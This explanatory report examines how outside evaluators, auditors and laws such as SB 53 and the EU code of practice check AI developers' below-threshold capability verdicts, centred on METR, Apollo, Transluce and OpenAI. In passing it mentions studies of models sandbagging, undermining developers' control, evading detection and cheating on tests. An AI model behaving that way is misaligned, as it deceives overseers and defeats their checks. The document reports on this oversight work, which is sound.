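METR tried to avoid this problem in early 2026 by assessing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used AI and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model. A company therefore can't avoid scrutiny by keeping a model internal, but a release may come months after the last assessment.

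### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and said that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information but can't veto what they publish.

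METR published its first major result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It concerns the pace of AI research, which Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

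This doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, even though the threshold also involves a doubling. If the pace is twice what it was, and AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase, the pace without AI would be 2 − *s* times the old one. AI has then multiplied the pace by

2 / (2 − *s*).

The factor is 1.33 if AI accounts for half of the increase, 1.6 if it accounts for three quarters, and 2 only if it accounts for all of it. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI progress as a whole.

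METR's access showed how much a short public statement can leave out. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference between 1.97 and two is much smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate, so the public wording conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had.

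The public can't repeat METR's analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and list which important evidence it couldn't discuss. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full version. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

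Readers therefore have to trust METR, and not everyone does. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't withdraw. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would normally have to decline the work. METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies have given it free access to their models.

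As Gyges points out, METR can't force Anthropic to do anything. But METR published the 1.97 figure and disclosed the redactions, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply repeat what the company wants to hear. A second evaluator with the same access and different ties would make METR's independence easier to judge.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them.

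None of the four is assigned to check a capability threshold. OpenAI said the first assessments would focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate assessment of its monitors. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers debug and monitor training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.

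Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the work most similar to checking a verdict, because Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's evaluations. But those evaluations test alignment, and the pilot lasts only six weeks. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will publish what it requested and received. It accepts no payment beyond the cost of computing and facilities.

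OpenAI can ask all its assessors to remove confidential information or delay publication. Transluce also can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. If an assessor had found in early August that Astra was more dangerous than OpenAI thought, a rule like this would have kept the finding from the public. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, but no outside regulator is listed as a recipient.

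Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The same rule would seriously hinder an assessment of self-improvement, where researchers' experience with a model is some of the best evidence available.

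In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees without advance approval can approach Apollo's team, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had appointed them voluntarily, but agreed that it hadn't kept the promise.

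### The auditors promised for the end of 2026

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The promise follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic says the companies pledged in the accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

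An audit of internal controls could establish that OpenAI ran the tests it listed, sent a full report to its Safety Advisory Group and recorded the group's reasons. That would be useful because outsiders can't see any of this now. But a company can follow its procedure perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict if the tests are poor. The announced deadlines don't show whether auditors will also assess the verdict, or whether the public will see their findings.

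| Outside body | Does it judge the capability threshold? | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, before release | No; it reports results and its own view of the model's abilities | OpenAI summarises the work in its system card; AISI publishes some results itself |
| Irregular, before release | No; it reports results and its own view of the model's abilities | OpenAI summarises the work in its system card |
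| Apollo, before release | No; it tests for deception and sandbagging | OpenAI summarises the work in its system card |
| METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes for Critical self-improvement, no for High | METR published its own findings |
| METR, inside Anthropic | It assesses the pace of research, on which the threshold depends | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| METR and Apollo, inside OpenAI | No; they assess alignment and monitoring | They publish; OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
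| Transluce, inside OpenAI | No; it reviews alignment evaluations | It publishes, except on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Goodfire, inside OpenAI | No; it analyses training and the insides of models | It publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Auditors due by 31 December | Not settled | Not settled |

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2026). A California State Assembly committee amended the bill to add capability thresholds before it became law, according to the committee's analysis. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary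 of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which it involved outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't set a capability threshold or specify how much evidence a rule-out needs, so a developer can make compliance easier by writing vaguer commitments. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, but Fortune reported in August 2026 that the company now wanted California to go further. One expert suggested that tougher rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

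OpenAI now uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, and its thresholds don't fully match those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the governance framework, an incident is severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework. For cybersecurity, the second and third of the governance framework's three risk tiers closely resemble the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

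Self-improvement, however, falls under a broader category called loss of control. A model reaches that category's second tier if its impact is roughly that of a human expert on long, complex tasks and it can reliably evade detection. A model could help every researcher as much as a good engineer would and still fall below this tier because it can't reliably evade detection. OpenAI's verdict on High self-improvement therefore has no exact counterpart in the document that California can enforce.

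New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will similarly require developers to publish safety plans. They will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, while California generally allows 15 days. Prompt incident reports could help outsiders check a below-threshold verdict more than another published plan would, because an incident may reveal an ability that the tests missed.

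The European Union requests more detail, but most of it stays private. Its code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk. In it, they must explain why the risk is acceptable, describe their safety margin and identify foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. OpenAI says it documents such conditions. These reports are close to what critics want from system cards, but the code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

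For a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed, the code doesn't require outside evaluators for the risk in question or a published summary. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known features that could raise the risk. Small gains that don't materially increase the risk don't count. The older model must have gone through the full assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the code appeared. This makes it harder for a developer to extend one verdict through a long series of models, each slightly better than the last.

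GPT-6 Luna would probably qualify in cybersecurity if GPT-5.6 Sol were the reference model, because Luna scored lower. Whether GPT-6 Sol would qualify is less certain, because it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym when both produced the same amount of output. Someone would have to decide whether that gain materially increased the risk.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California law, by deploying the model without the required safeguards against misalignment (Fortune, 2026). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving or sabotaging its developers.

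OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous". It cited the model's system card, where it had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. OpenAI said proxy tests and its experts' judgement showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

OpenAI was in effect relying on a second, weaker rule-out. Long-range autonomy is a research category, so OpenAI has no High threshold or fixed test for it. The Midas Project's reading of the text is also more natural, because the framework's main table requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of any model at High in cybersecurity, with no condition about autonomy. A company may clarify an unclear rule, but OpenAI did so in the document where it first had to apply the rule.

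There appears to have been no public ruling or penalty over the allegation by early December 2026. A similar complaint would be harder to make now that OpenAI complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Governance Framework. In that framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures to reduce risk to an acceptable level, but the section on safety mitigations doesn't specify a fixed list of safeguards for each tier.

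Outsiders can also challenge a verdict by comparing an incident with a threshold's wording. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that an OpenAI model in internal use looked "awfully like" it had met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on "a plain reading". Neither had access to OpenAI's tests, so they couldn't show how much human help the model had received or how well protected its targets were. But they raised the question publicly on 25 July, two weeks before OpenAI announced it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra.

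### What critics want developers to report

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has long tracked AI companies' safety practices, made the main criticism of published rule-outs in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Companies reported scores that often looked high, then concluded their models lacked dangerous capabilities without explaining how the scores supported this. They seldom specified what result would have changed their minds. They also disclosed too little about elicitation for readers to estimate how much better the models could have done.

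A later review by METR (2026), which had better access, found similar problems. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The argument depended heavily on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original document. It was persuaded by its own tests and by the lack of any public sign, after the model's release, that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field.

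METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on material not available to ordinary readers, including a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier METR review. Anthropic was expected to revise its public text in response. An outside review can therefore improve the argument that a model falls below a threshold, even if the verdict stays the same.

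Developers have some reasonable replies. OpenAI describes its verdicts as judgements based on all the evidence, so no single score would necessarily change one. Anthropic argues that publishing some of the information would help criminals or competitors. OpenAI has also become more specific since 2025, at least in biology, where it publishes a warning level for each main test and explains where the level came from.

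A developer can state a rule in advance and still leave room for judgment. For example, it could announce that any two of five specified results would lead it to treat the model as High, then explain any later departure from that rule. Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold test questions or exploit details than a passing score. If a developer considers even the score sensitive, it could give its criteria to AISI or METR before testing begins and let them confirm afterwards that the criteria hadn't changed.

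STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025, would make meeting many of these demands routine. It covers tests of chemical and biological capability, but most of it would suit cyber and self-improvement tests equally well. Developers would report how each test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how people performed for comparison. They would also explain what their conclusion is based on and what evidence would have overturned it. A developer could report all of this and still run bad tests, but readers would be able to see the flaws.

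AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work. Transluce will use it to document its access and restrictions at OpenAI. These details help readers interpret a reassuring result. Finding no problem in three days with a restricted model is much weaker evidence than finding none in three months with access to the company's records.

### A checklist for reading a rule-out

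Readers can ask these questions about any verdict that a model is below a threshold. The answers on the right are for OpenAI's verdict that no GPT-5.6 model reached High in self-improvement.

| Question | GPT-5.6 and High self-improvement |
|---|---|
| Does the developer rule the threshold out, or only say that it lacks proof? | It rules High out for all three models |
| Do the tests measure what the threshold describes? | Only in part; they measure set technical tasks, while the threshold concerns help to every researcher |
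| Which version did the developer test? | The July versions; OpenAI kept the verdict for the August updates without repeating the tests |
| Could more effort have raised the scores? | Probably; OpenAI halved the time on one test and left out a stronger scaffold on another |
| What result would have changed the verdict? | OpenAI's written explanation gives no score |
| Are the low scores true ones? | Apollo saw no sandbagging under one incentive, but OpenAI gave zero for cheating on one test, which may hide some ability |
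| Has an outsider judged the same threshold? | No; METR judged only Critical |
| Has later evidence supported the verdict? | Yes; GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on the debugging test and still scored below the High warning level |

The last answer is the best reason to believe the verdict, though nobody could have known it in July. If OpenAI was right about Astra in September, it was very probably right about the weaker Sol two months earlier. This isn't conclusive, because Astra may have fallen just short of that warning level, and the level itself may be too high.
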